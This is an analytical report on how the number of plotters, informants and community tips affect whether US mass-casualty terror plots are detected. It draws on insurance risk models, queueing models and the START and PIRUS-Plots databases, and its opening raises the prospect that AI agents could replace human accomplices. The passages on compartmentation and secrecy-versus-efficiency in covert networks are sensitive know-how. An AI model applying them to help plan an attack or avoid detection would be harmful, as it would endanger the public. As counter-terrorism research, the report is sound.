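# Accomplices, informants and group size in mass-casualty plots

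## Why more people could mean a greater chance of detection

A mass-casualty plot is a plan to kill or injure many people (four or more, in the US database PIRUS-Plots). Some plotters work alone, while others recruit accomplices, who knowingly help to plan, prepare or carry out the attack. Terrorism researchers and insurance modellers have argued that accomplices endanger a plot as well as help it, because each one may talk, change sides or make a mistake in front of a witness. If they are right, plotters' need for help has been protecting the public, and that protection would weaken if AI agents (AI systems that plan and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal) did the work of a team.

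The claim is that, other things being equal, the more people take part in a plot, the more likely the authorities are to learn of it before the attack. The main difficulty is that a plot with ten members seldom resembles a plot with one in other respects.

### Who can end a plot

An accomplice who loses heart can end a plot by confessing or by becoming a defector, a member who leaves the group and reveals what it does. An informant is a person in or near a plot who secretly reports on it to the authorities. Woo (2016), in *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism*, gives as examples reformed extremists and former convicts who inform in return for a shorter sentence. An undercover officer is an official who poses as a sympathiser or accomplice. Woo (2013), in *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, recounts that in 2005 Kazi Rahman tried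 to buy three sub-machine guns from "Mohamed", an undercover officer who worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service.

People outside the plot can also expose it. A bystander tip is a report from a relative, a shopkeeper or a stranger. It often follows leakage, in which a plotter reveals the intent to attack through a threat, a boast or an online post. It can also follow a preparatory act, a step towards the attack that others could notice, such as a purchase or a visit to the target. But people who notice warning signs may not report them. Before a married couple shot fourteen people dead in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, a neighbour saw odd late-night activity in their garage but kept quiet for fear of seeming to profile them. People close to Bilal Hadfi, one of the Paris attackers of November 2015, watched him grow more radical and stayed silent, which Woo attributes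 to family loyalty.

Tips and undercover officers can also catch a lone attacker. Woo even thinks that officers posing as helpers work best against people on their own, who lack the skill or means to attack and go looking for them. An FBI sting of this kind stopped an attack planned for New Year's Eve 2015 in Rochester, New York. The search for an accomplice exposes such a person, so a plot recorded as having one member may still have been discovered because that person sought help.

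A foiled plot is one that the authorities stop before the attack. In a failed plot, the attacker goes ahead, but error or malfunction defeats the attempt. A successful plot is one that the attacker carries out. *Paris in the Winter* (Woo, 2015) uses the same three categories. Counting every harmless attack as foiled would credit the police with the car bomb left outside a London nightclub in 2007, which did not go off, although nobody had detected the two men who left it. Detection also does not guarantee that the authorities will foil a plot. French authorities already knew of all three men who attacked the Bataclan concert hall in Paris in 2015.

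### The simplest model

Suppose that every participant has the same probability *p* of exposing the plot at some point before the attack, and that one participant's conduct has no bearing on another's. Each of them then keeps the secret safe with probability 1 − *p*. A plot of *n* people stays secret only if all of them do, which has probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of detection is whatever remains:

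P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.25, one person faces a 25% chance of detection, three people 58% and ten people 94%. Each additional member cuts the group's remaining chance of secrecy by a quarter, so the second member adds 19 percentage points to the risk of detection and the tenth adds only 2.

The risk of detection depends heavily on *p*. At *p* = 0.02, a group of ten faces a risk of about 18%, lower than that of a single person at *p* = 0.25. The formula guarantees only that the risk rises with group size for a given *p*. Whether it rises enough to matter depends on how often real participants give themselves away.

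The quantity *p* also includes the chance that a participant's relatives, colleagues or online acquaintances notice something and report it. A person with 29 such contacts, each with a 1% chance of doing so, has a *p* of about 0.25 without confessing to anyone. Gordon Woo, the best-known advocate of the argument, thinks about it in a similar way. An article setting out his case in PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, describes the combined social network of a cell's members as an expanding target for the intelligence services.

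### Woo's figures for insurers

Woo is the chief architect of the terrorism model at Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which sells catastrophe risk models to insurers. Insurers covering city-centre property need to know how often a large attack will get past the police, and RMS gives them a probability that depends on the size of the group. RMS's *Success of Terrorist Plots in U.S. is Dependent on Size of Terrorist Network* (2010) put the chance of foiling a cell of three at twice that of foiling a lone attacker, and the chance of foiling a cell of ten at up to 95%. RMS had just rebuilt this part of its product, and Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the new method used cell size, the complexity of the planned attack and an analysis of terrorists' social networks.

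| People in the plot | Simple formula, *p* = 0.25 | RMS model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26% |
| 2 | 44% | 46% |
| 3 | 58% | 60% |
| 5 | 76% | 78% |
| 10 | 94% | 95% |

Setting *p* at 0.26 reproduces all ten values that Woo gives, for groups of one to ten, to within a percentage point. This agreement proves little, because his stated reasoning is the same as that behind the formula: a plot escapes only if every operative avoids a compromising communication, and the chance of that is the product of the individual chances. In effect, the table contains one number, the 26% for a lone attacker, and the rest follow from it by arithmetic. RMS obtained its figures from network analysis, not by counting how many lone attackers and groups of ten the police had caught and missed.

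In slides from 2013, Woo presents the ten values as the probability of stopping a plot, and explains them by indiscretions that may turn any outside contact into a way for investigators to discover the plot. In a 2016 paper, Woo gives the same ten values as the yield of electronic surveillance alone, at the intensity practised by US and British agencies, and adds that tip-offs, informants and undercover work increase it further. The two descriptions can hardly both be right. Woo also notes in the later paper that plotters turned to encryption after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance, yet the values are unchanged.

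RMS offers two pieces of support. Its *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper on whether Congress should renew federal backing for terrorism insurance, says that the frequency of attacks implied by the company's model for the decade after September 2001 agrees with the record after allowing for near misses. This checks only the total, which many different slopes could produce. The other support is a message from Osama bin Laden, who advised using no more than ten men for a large operation against the United States. The message shows that an experienced organiser believed big teams were risky, but not whether the risk for ten is 95% or 50%.

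The figures are a modeller's judgement about mostly jihadist plots in countries with strong security services, so quoting them as a measured detection rate would be misleading. They can still be useful to insurers, who have to use some estimate.

### Where the assumptions bend

Independence is the easiest assumption to doubt, and RMS itself gives a counterexample. The two men who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 were brothers, so, as the white paper notes, word could leak from only one family. If two plotters share all 29 of the contacts in the earlier example, and those contacts are the only danger, the pair's risk stays at 25% instead of rising to 44%. For couples and close friends, the risk falls somewhere in between. Shared contacts always make the true risk lower than the formula's figure, and this probably matters a good deal, because people tend to recruit those they already trust.

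The assumption of equal risk per person also fails. Within a group, a mix of careful and careless members is only slightly more likely to be detected than a uniform group with the same average *p*. Differences between groups matter far more. If half of all plots consist of careful people with *p* = 0.05 and half of careless people with *p* = 0.45, the average is still 0.25 and lone plotters still face a 25% risk. But the authorities would detect only 70% of ten-person plots, rather than the 94% the formula predicts, because most of the careful groups would escape detection. The gap widens if careful organisers are also the ones who manage to assemble ten people.

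The formula also does not account for how long a plot lasts. *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (2012), by Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, identified 35 plots that ended between September 2001 and June 2011, 28 of them in arrests and 7 in an attempted or completed attack. Because the exact day a plot begins is unknown, Kaplan used court papers to find a date before which each plot had not started and a date by which it certainly had. He could do this for 30 of the 35. He estimated a mean duration of 270 days, with 95% of plots lasting between 33 and 750 days.

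That is a wide range, and the risk of detection should grow with time. Suppose one person's risk is 25% over 270 days and builds up at a steady rate. Over 33 days it would be about 3%, and over 750 days about 55%. On this view, risk depends on the number of people multiplied by time. Three people who finish in a third of the time run the same risk as one person working alone, while a lone plotter who has to learn everything from scratch may have as much total exposure as a team.

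However, Kaplan's durations end at the attack or the arrest, whichever came first, so they understate how long the foiled plots would have needed. They also include time when the police were already watching. In the plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey, a cooperating witness went with one of the men to look over the target in August 2006, and the arrests came the following May.

The hardest problem is undetected plots. RMS counts plots from court convictions, and Woo argues that this misses little, since RMS already knew of every plot in a book on Al Qaeda plots by the New York police's director of intelligence analysis. But that only compares one list of known plots with another. Woo's own account of San Bernardino suggests that RMS's method could miss some. The male attacker, Syed Rizwan Farook, had allegedly planned earlier shootings with a friend, at a college and on a motorway.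 The two dropped the idea, and no official heard of it until Farook carried out the San Bernardino attack with a different accomplice.

Kaplan estimates the number of jihadist plots under way in the United States at any moment by multiplying the rate at which they start by their average length, which gives 2.64, or roughly three. He acknowledges that the estimate leaves out plots that fizzle out on their own. Their omission raises any detection rate drawn from his sample. Arrests ended 28 of the 35 plots, or 80%. If another 15 plots had lapsed unnoticed, the authorities would have caught 28 of 50, or 56%. Nobody knows whether lone plotters give up more often than groups do, so omitting abandoned plots could hide a real effect of group size on detection or create a false one.

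### What extra people bring

According to PropertyCasualty360's account of Woo's argument, a plot needs specialist training and expertise within the team to have a reasonable prospect of success, and some kinds of attack require a sizeable group. Accomplices also supply labour and can check one another's work. The London car bomb of 2007 illustrates the drawback of a small group, since the two men involved escaped detection but then failed.

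The model captures this with a second term, *q*, the chance that a plot works if nobody stops it. The chance of a successful attack is then (1 − *p*)^*n* × *q*, and *q* may itself rise with *n*. Suppose *p* is again 0.25, and a lone attacker's plan works 20% of the time and a three-person plan 60% of the time. The lone attacker succeeds in 0.75 × 0.20 = 15% of cases and the trio in 0.42 × 0.60 = 25%, even though the trio is more than twice as likely to be found out. One more accomplice raises the chance of success whenever *q* grows by a larger factor than 1/(1 − *p*), which is an increase of more than a third at *p* = 0.25 but only about 5% at *p* = 0.05.

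In US data, larger groups have carried out their plots more often than smaller ones, but this does not settle whether each accomplice adds to the risk of detection. Larger groups could succeed more often even if each accomplice did add to that risk, provided that the tasks were hard enough for the benefit of help to outweigh the added risk, or that *p* were low.

Mathematicians who study covert networks describe the same tension as a trade-off between secrecy and efficiency. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, review a model by Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers in which members are points and their lines of communication are links. The efficiency score equals 1 when everyone can talk directly to everyone else, and falls as messages have to pass through more people. The secrecy score is the share of the network that investigators would still not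 know about after exposing one member. The best network has the highest product of the two scores. Dense networks do best when exposing one member reveals little about the others. As links become easier to trace, sparse networks, in which most members know few of the others, do better. Practitioners call the corresponding habit compartmentation. Each member is told only what their task requires, which makes coordination slower and poorer.

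The secrecy score, however, measures how much of an organisation survives a loss, not the chance in the simple formula. Losing one member may end a single plot, however little that member knew about the others. The review also cites a result for groups in which everyone is linked to everyone, so that one capture exposes all. Above a certain size, detection becomes very likely, and that size is inversely proportional to the square of the chance of detection per link. If the authorities double that chance, the size drops to a quarter.

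Real groups do not seem to work out solutions to these problems in advance. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study of the cells behind attacks in Madrid and at five places in South East Asia. All of the cells became more densely connected as the attack approached, and they did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. The researchers suggest that preparing an attack takes up the members' attention, and that ties between people who already know each other are hard to rebuild. If that is typical, *p* rises towards the end of a plot, when the members most need to talk.

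Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success, Lethality, and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found a pattern that fits the trade-off. Attack networks tied to Al Qaeda's core and to its affiliated periphery averaged about thirteen and fourteen members. They had fewer internal connections than cells of sympathisers, which averaged just over ten members, and they succeeded less often. Their discipline in limiting connections may have made them less effective. They may equally have chosen harder targets or drawn more attention from intelligence services, and averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. On Woo's figures, groups this large should hardly ever evade a strong security service.

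### Kaplan's queue

Detection depends on people searching for plots as well as on plotters giving themselves away. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models that search with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Plots are the customers and undercover agents are the servers, where an "agent" may be an officer, an informant or the two working as a unit. Unlike in a shop, the servers have to find the customers, and a plot that goes undetected for long enough leaves the queue when the plotters attack. An agent who finds a plot is busy with it until the arrests and cannot search for others.

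Kaplan's worked example uses invented figures, since the real ones are secret. It has 100 new plots a year, each needing a year on average to reach an attack, and 30 agents. A free agent finds any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, and then spends three months on it. The system settles at about 40 undetected plots, with 15 agents busy and 15 searching. The free agents find 60 plots a year and the other 40 become attacks, so the detection rate is 60%. Doubling the force to 60 agents raises the number of plots stopped from 60 to 80, and 90 agents bring it to only about 87. If the number of plots doubles while the force stays at 30, the share stopped falls from 60% to about 44%, because more of the agents are tied up. Unlike the simple formula, in which a plot's risk of detection depends only on its own members, Kaplan's model makes that risk depend on how many other plots there are.

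False leads make real plots harder to detect. Kaplan (2026), in lecture slides also titled *Terror Queues*, cites a US Justice Department audit that found the FBI had documented about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats between July 2004 and November 2007, the overwhelming majority with no connection to terrorism. In the extended model, an agent who follows a false lead is as busy as one who follows a real plot. Kaplan illustrates this with Israel, where official figures for 2000 to 2007 imply that 19 suicide bombings a year succeeded and the authorities stopped 66, a rate of 77.6%. If there are 50 teams and only one stopped "plot" in ten is real, about 37 teams would be following false leads at any moment and about 4 would be on real plots. The 77.6% is an input to this calculation, so it does not test the model. Kaplan also assumes that agents who find a plot always stop it in time,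 which the Bataclan attack contradicts, and that the level of terrorism stays roughly constant.

The model does not include group size, but a larger group may be easier to find and may need more or less time to carry out an attack. In the worked example, with 15 agents free, they find a given plot at a rate of 1.5 a year while it moves towards an attack at a rate of 1 a year, so its chance of detection is 60%. If a three-person plot is three times as easy to find and takes just as long, that chance rises to 82%. If it also moves towards an attack three times as fast, the chance is 60%, the same as for a lone plotter.

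## Did larger groups fail more often? Two databases of US plots

Larger plots failed less often than smaller ones in the American Terrorism Study, though they should fail more often if every accomplice adds to the plotters' danger. Researchers at the University of Arkansas compile this database, mainly from the records of federal terrorism prosecutions. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, used it in *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016) to compare 504 plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015.

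The researchers could determine how many people took part in 475 of the plots. They counted everyone who helped with planning or preparation, including people who never faced charges. They treated partial successes as successes and put all other plots in one category, whether someone stopped the plot, the plotters cancelled it or the device failed completely.

| Feature of the plot | Plots | Succeeded, at least in part |
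|---|---|---|
| One participant | 205 | 50.2% |
| Two or three participants | 132 | 60.6% |
| Four or more participants | 138 | 73.2% |
| 0–2 known preparatory acts | 147 | 68.0% |
| 3–5 acts | 64 | 60.9% |
| 6–10 acts | 50 | 54.0% |
| More than 10 acts | 81 | 23.5% |
| Planned over 0–21 days | 60 | 83.3% |
| 22–90 days | 47 | 66.0% |
| 91–120 days | 16 | 37.5% |
| More than 120 days | 139 | 59.7% |

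These results are incompatible with a 25% risk of detection per person, the figure used in most of the earlier examples. At that risk, a group of four would go undetected only 32% of the time, so it could not succeed 73% of the time however competent it was. If everyone ran the same risk and detection always stopped a plot, the risk per person in a group of four was at most about 7.5%. START allows that extra members may become a handicap beyond some size, but the table can't show what that size is because its top category combines groups of four with groups as large as twenty.

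### Counting people and counting acts

The success rate fell from 68% for plots with two or fewer preparatory acts to 23.5% for those with more than ten. START uses this to explain why groups did better, though it calls the explanation "largely conjecture". If an attack takes roughly the same number of purchases, meetings and visits whoever carries it out, a lone plotter has to do all of them, while a group can share them out so that no member attracts much attention.

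Sharing out purchases helps a group only if suspicion builds up around a person. A shopkeeper who reports every odd purchase will do so regardless of what else the buyer has bought.

The premise that the number of acts stays constant is also wrong. In *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors*, a longer study of the same database, Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues found six or more preparatory acts in 27% of incidents with one offender, 44% of those with two or three, and 52% of those with four or more. Each member of a large group may still commit fewer acts than a lone plotter, so some dilution is possible. But if extra acts caused failure, larger groups should have failed more often, unless some other advantage outweighed the extra exposure.

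The number of known acts partly reflects how closely the police were watching. Most of the acts in START's data come from indictments, where prosecutors list them as charges or as steps in a conspiracy. A plot that an informant has followed for months will have a long list of acts and will usually end in arrests. Smith and colleagues found no recorded meetings in 71% of single-offender incidents. In the other 29%, the offender had met undercover officers or people who helped unknowingly. Because detection can lengthen the list of acts as well as result from them, the drop to 23.5% probably overstates how much each additional act endangers a plot.

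Groups had only a modest advantage in planning time. Incidents with two or three offenders were the most likely to be planned in 20 days or less (31%, compared with 19% for lone offenders), which would leave less time for them to be detected. But 31% of groups of four or more planned for longer than 286 days, compared with 23% of lone offenders.

Smith and colleagues had expected larger groups to fail more often. In its summary of the research, IUPUI, the Indianapolis university where Gruenewald taught, links failure to sophisticated plans, many preparatory acts and long planning, but not to group size.

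### Who was in the groups

Movements differed greatly in how many people they used and how often they succeeded. Smith and colleagues, whose data run to October 2016, give figures for five movements.

| Movement | One offender | Four or more | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental and animal rights | 12.5% | 33.0% | 78.4% |
| Far left | 8.6% | 40.0% | 76.2% |
| Far right | 54.5% | 17.4% | 59.7% |
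| Al-Qaeda and associated movements | 62.5% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| Islamic State | 42.9% | 11.9% | 25.0% |

The movements that worked in groups were the ones that usually succeeded, and this could account for nearly all of START's result. If group size made no difference within any movement, a far-right plot would have a 59.7% chance of success whether one person or ten took part. With each movement weighted by its number of incidents, the mix of movements alone would then produce success rates of about 47% for one offender, 62% for two or three and 68% for four or more. START's actual figures were 50%, 61% and 73%.

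Group size alone does not explain why some movements succeeded more often than others. If it did, every movement's success rate would lie between about 55% and 65%, but the actual rates range from 25% to 78%. Size may still have had some effect, but the database gives little reason to believe that adding people to a given plot improved its chances.

Environmental attacks probably explain part of the link between larger groups and higher success rates, because they were mostly attacks on property and were easy to carry out. Half of them took 20 days or less to plan, and 96% fell into the least sophisticated category. One environmental network, known as "the family", had more than twenty participants, but its simple methods kept its planning short. Without the environmental incidents, expected success rates still rise with group size, from 44% to 52% to 61%. The rest of the link comes from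 far-left groups, which were large and successful, and from jihadists, who usually failed and seldom worked in large teams. In a separate dataset, START (2017) found that two-thirds of jihadist plots against the US homeland involved one person, and a further 16.7% involved two.

The far-left groups are the hardest case for the theory that having more members exposes a plot. Two-thirds of their incidents had six or more preparatory acts, 56% took over 286 days to plan, and 92% fell into the most sophisticated category. By all three measures, they should have been easy to catch. Their apparent success may partly reflect the database's practice of counting incidents rather than groups. If a cell carries out five bombings and is arrested while preparing a sixth, the database records five successes and one failure, an 83% success rate, even though the police eventually caught every member. A lone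 attacker caught at the first attempt appears as a single failure. Counting this way makes groups that wage long campaigns look safer from arrest than they are.

Relying on federal prosecutions probably distorts the comparison in the same direction. A lone attacker who dies at the scene leaves nobody to prosecute, whereas an attack by several people is more likely to leave a survivor or a helper who can stand trial. The database may therefore omit many lone attackers who succeeded.

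Within a single movement, the result can reverse. In *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes*, Klein, Gruenewald and Smith (2016) used the same database to study 88 far-right incidents between 1980 and 2002. They found that success was associated with acting alone, vulnerable targets, conventional weapons and fewer preparatory acts. The sample was small, but a reversal is what one would expect if the overall pattern came from the mix of movements.

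### Plots meant to kill

PIRUS-Plots is better suited to the question because it separates attacks on people from attacks on property. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) introduced the database, which covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021, coded from court papers, news reports and other public sources. It contains 674 mass-casualty plots, 284 plots to harm fewer than four people, 243 property crimes and 232 financial crimes. It excludes threats alone and includes only cases in which someone took at least one real step towards the crime, such as trying to obtain a weapon or watching a target.

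The researchers used two definitions of success. Under the looser one, a plot succeeds if the attacker uses the weapon, even if nobody is hurt. Under the stricter one, the attacker must achieve the immediate goal, which for a mass-casualty plot means killing or injuring at least four people.

| Outcome | Property crimes | Plots to harm fewer than four | Mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foiled | 14.4% | 41.4% | 63.8% |
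| Failed | 9.1% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Weapon used | 76.5% | 51.6% | 27.9% |
| Goal achieved (included in the row above) | 76.1% | 46.1% | 9.1% |

Jensen and colleagues classify 92% of environmental and animal-rights events as non-violent property crimes. The authorities foiled mass-casualty plots more than four times as often as property crimes, and only one mass-casualty plot in eleven harmed as many people as intended. We can therefore infer very little about plots to kill from a success rate drawn largely from arson and sabotage.

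The types of crime and the policing also changed over the years, which could mislead anyone comparing lone plotters with groups. People acting alone were responsible for 38% of the crimes in 1990–2000 and 71% in 2011–2021, while the share of plots that achieved their goal fell from 48% to 25%. Working alone did not necessarily make plotters less effective, because property crimes also shrank from 34% of the total to 10%, and mass-casualty plots grew from 34% to 55%. The FBI had 35 Joint Terrorism Task Forces, which combine federal and local investigators, before September 2001, and more than 100 by 2005.

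Jensen and colleagues do not publish success rates by number of participants, but two of their totals suggest that larger violent plots succeeded less often. About 335 of the 958 violent plots, or 35%, ended with the use of a weapon. Their statistical analysis counts each person in each plot separately, so a plot with five known members counts five times, and on that basis the rate falls to 456 out of 1,532, or 30%. If both totals cover the same plots, the successful ones had about 1.4 known participants on average and the unsuccessful ones about 1.7.

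That is the opposite of START's result and concerns the plots that matter here, but it is weak evidence. Prosecutors who have watched a conspiracy for months can charge everyone on its fringes, which would make foiled plots look larger. The difference could also arise because groups attempt harder attacks.

### What the regression measured

Jensen and colleagues used logistic regression to separate such influences. This method estimates how each feature of a plot is associated with success when the other measured features are the same. The results are odds ratios, the numbers by which each feature multiplies the odds of success. Those odds are the successes divided by the failures, here 456 divided by 1,076, or 0.42.

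Each additional connection to another extremist raised the odds of success by 26% (odds ratio 1.26). If a plot started with the average 30% chance of success, one more connection would raise that to about 35%, and three would raise it to about 46%. Trying to recruit people for the plot cut the odds by 82% (odds ratio 0.18), which would lower the same 30% chance to about 7%. Acting alone had no statistically significant effect.

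These results can both be true because having connections is different from recruiting. The researchers counted as a connection any criminal extremist the person had ties to, including people who had no part in the plot. The median number of connections was two, and the highest was 47. Recruiting means trying to bring in someone new. Two old friends who radicalised together can plan an attack without recruiting anyone. A person with no connections may go online to look for help and find an undercover officer. Lone offenders tried to recruit others in 16% of their incidents.

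The results therefore fit the idea that plotters benefit from accomplices they already trust and risk exposure when they look for new ones, but they do not establish it. Police who intervene early will catch people who are still recruiting, and an informant who offers to join a plot may prompt the recruitment attempt that later appears in the file. Either would produce a low odds ratio even if recruiting had not led the police to the plot.

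The regression's finding of "no significant effect" does not show that acting alone makes no difference. The estimated odds ratio for acting alone was 2.14, which would raise a 30% chance to 48%. But the margin of error is wide, and the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage (an odds ratio of about 0.8) to a nearly sixfold increase in the odds.

A deeper problem is that the analysis controls for informants and bystander tips, which are how accomplices are supposed to endanger a plot. An informant cut the odds of success by 93%, and a bystander tip cut them by 92%. If a larger group is in danger because one of its members may be an informant, then comparing only plots that are alike in having or lacking one removes much of that danger from the estimate.

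A smaller version of the regression leaves out informants and tips and includes only variables about the offenders. In this version, the odds ratio for acting alone falls from 2.14 to 0.71, which suggests a disadvantage, though again not a significant one. If informants were the main danger in having accomplices, the ratio should have risen. But the smaller version also leaves out the choice of target and the type of attack, so the change may have nothing to do with informants.

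On the stricter definition of success, the odds ratio for connections drops to 0.99, which is effectively no effect. The odds ratio for recruiting is 0.49 and no longer significant. Informants and tips still greatly reduce the odds of success, and mass-casualty plots have 91% lower odds of achieving their goal than smaller violent plots. Connections seem to have helped people get as far as using a weapon, but not to do what they intended with it.

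Harder plots tend to need more people, which complicates all of these comparisons. Jensen and colleagues allow for this by marking bombings and assassinations as difficult, and find that the odds of success are 82% lower for them. This adjustment is crude because a small pipe bomb and a truck bomb get the same mark. If groups attempt the more ambitious attacks, some of the resulting failures will be wrongly attributed to group size.

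A British study found a pattern similar to START's. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024), in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, compared 143 people sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Some 30% of those who acted alone completed their plan, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. The mix of movements differed from that in the United States, since Islamist extremists tended to attack in groups and the extreme right alone or in pairs. But the study counts convicted people, so a successful plot with eight members counts as eight successes, and it leaves out attackers who died.

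### The largest attacks

PIRUS-Plots includes only people who radicalised in the United States, so it leaves out the attacks of 11 September 2001. The nineteen hijackers killed almost 3,000 people, about five times the 573 deaths from all the violent attacks that Jensen and colleagues recorded over 32 years. Adding 9/11 to the database would barely change the success rate of large groups, but it would greatly increase any estimate of the harm they do.

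Helfstein and Wright studied attack networks of the kind that PIRUS-Plots omits. Their list covers 23 attacks and attempts from 1993 to 2003 and, like PIRUS-Plots, leaves out 9/11. Plots by Al Qaeda's core succeeded 50% of the time, those by its affiliated periphery 67%, and those by sympathisers 100%. The sympathisers also had the smallest networks, but this is weak evidence that larger groups fail more often. The sympathisers account for only two attacks, one in Morocco and one in Israel, and the periphery succeeded more often than the core despite having slightly larger networks.

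Location seems to have mattered more. Eight of the 23 entries are listed under the United States or western Europe, and three of those succeeded, none after 1996. Of the other 15, 11 succeeded. This fits Woo's view that large teams struggle against strong security services, although 9/11 would have added a success to the western total. The choice of target explains little. Three of the five attacks on military, police or diplomatic targets succeeded, about the same share as the rest.

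The core's attacks killed or injured 452 people on average, compared with 173 for the periphery and 13 for the sympathisers. The 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Kenya caused 5,223 casualties, and without it the core's average falls to 18. Large teams caused far more harm than anyone else, but only on rare occasions.

Lone attackers can also kill many people. Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 without accomplices. Seventeen of the 23 attacks in Helfstein and Wright's list each killed and injured fewer than 77 people in total. *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a more typical case. Shamsud-Din Jabbar killed 14 people with a car in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, the deadliest jihadist attack in nearly a decade. CSIS argues that his isolation and simple method gave the authorities few chances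 to discover the plan, but also made the attack far less destructive than an operation like 9/11.

CNA (2025), a US research organisation, calls lone actors the deadliest terrorist threat in the United States and reports that the literature finds them harder to catch because they leave few traces. In 2011–2021, people acting alone were responsible for 72% of the mass-casualty crimes in PIRUS-Plots. With that share of the plots, they could cause most of the deaths even if the police caught them as often as they caught groups.

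## How police learned of the plots they stopped

The authorities foiled about 430 of the mass-casualty plots in the PIRUS-Plots database. Jensen and colleagues found that the authorities first learned of about 18 of these, or 4.3%, from a member of the group involved.

| How the authorities learned of the plot | Share of foiled mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|
| Tip from the community | 33.0% |
| Informant or undercover officer | 24.8% |
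| Separate criminal investigation | 13.7% |
| Social media | 9.9% |
| Family or friend | 9.6% |
| Member of the group | 4.3% |
| Surveillance | 1.9% |
| Bank | 0.2% |

Police learned of 43% of the foiled plots through tips from the community, relatives and friends, and of another 10% through social media. Relatives and friends presumably saw the most, yet they reported fewer than a third as many plots as other members of the public. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people closest to a suspect were the most reluctant to come forward. A threat posted online also reaches strangers, who have no loyalty to the suspect. In 58% of mass-casualty plots, someone involved expressed or implied a threat beforehand, sometimes to an informant.

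### How often members turned

Members gave away only 4.3% of the foiled plots, partly because a lone plotter has no accomplice who could inform on them. People acting alone were behind 72% of all mass-casualty crimes in 2011–2021. If they were behind the same share of the foiled plots, about 120 of the foiled plots had two or more participants, and members gave away 15% of those 120 plots. If only half of the foiled plots had a single participant, members gave away 8% of the group plots.

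The true figure could be much higher, because some informants may have been members. An accomplice who goes to the police and then stays in the group to report on it is both a member and an informant. Jensen and colleagues say informants are often past offenders or people with known links to extremist circles, but such people may or may not have been part of the plot. Together, the rows for members and for informants and undercover officers cover 29% of the foiled plots, about the same share as may have involved groups. The data are therefore consistent with insiders having exposed most of the groups, though many of them would have been officers or paid infiltrators.

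Anonymous tips are just as hard to interpret. *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl, 2011) describes an unsigned letter to the FBI's office in Buffalo, New York, which named eight men from nearby Lackawanna who had supposedly attended an Al Qaeda training camp. The writer may have been a neighbour, a relative or someone the recruiters had approached. A researcher working from public records can only call such a letter a tip from the community, even if a member of the group wrote it.

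The theory that larger groups are easier to detect does not require members to inform on the plot. If an accomplice's relative or colleague calls the police, the database records a tip from the family or the community. The low figure for members suggests that few accomplices lose heart and confess, but it does not show whether groups attract more tips than lone plotters do. Answering that question would require comparing tips across plots of different sizes, including plots that succeeded, and Jensen and colleagues do not publish that comparison.

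### Tips first, informants afterwards

Police often send in an informant after somebody else has reported the suspects. This happened with the plot against the Fort Dix army base, which was exposed by a video the plotters had made while training together. In January 2006, they took the video to an electronics shop to have it copied. A shop worker saw men firing what he thought were automatic rifles, talked to his family about it that night and called the police the next day. The FBI then hired an informant, who befriended the men and recorded more than 100 hours of conversation, and later added a second informant to check on the first. None of the plotters turned informant, and agents watched the group for 15 months before arresting six men.

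A researcher could file Fort Dix under tips, informants or surveillance, depending on whether the category records how the police learned of the plot or how they gathered evidence. The distinction matters in PIRUS-Plots, where Jensen and colleagues count 316 plots of all types that the authorities foiled with the help of informants or undercover officers. Judging by their figures on how the authorities first learned of plots, informants and officers were the original source in only about 145. If the two counts cover the same plots, the police first learned of more than half of the 316 from another source.

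Erik Dahl, who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, listed 176 plots against American targets in the United States and abroad between 1987 and October 2010. The plots on his list either were never carried out, or killed none of their intended victims and did no significant damage. Outside intervention stopped 128 of them, 15 failed in the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. Dahl could not establish the reason for the other 24.

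Of the 128 foiled plots, 89 were domestic and 39 were overseas. Informants, undercover officers or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the domestic plots, or 74%. Wiretaps and internet monitoring helped stop 11, chance encounters with the police eight, and the questioning of detainees seven. Some plots are counted in more than one category. Overseas, informants, undercover officers or tips from the public helped stop 14 plots, and foreign intelligence or military operations helped stop 22.

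In most of these cases, the authorities stopped the plot because somebody told them about a specific plot by specific people. Dahl uses these figures to dispute the common view that the authorities usually have the information they need and fail to "connect the dots". In PIRUS-Plots, too, tips from the public, family and friends, together with informants and undercover officers, account for 67% of the foiled mass-casualty plots.

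Dahl's figures can't show how much an informant reduces a plot's chances of success, because his list includes no successful attacks. He acknowledges that informants may also have been close to cells that did succeed. He puts informants, officers and members of the public in one category, so his 74% doesn't show how many accomplices turned against the plot.

Dahl later worked with Martha Crenshaw of Stanford University and the psychologist Margaret Wilson on a study that also includes plots that succeeded. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Fifteen succeeded completely and another ten had some success. Intervention wholly or partly foiled 82% of the plots. Surveillance was the main means in 36% of the foiled plots, an informant in 29%, a tip from the community in 14%, intervention in the field in 13% and a tip from the family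 in 3%.

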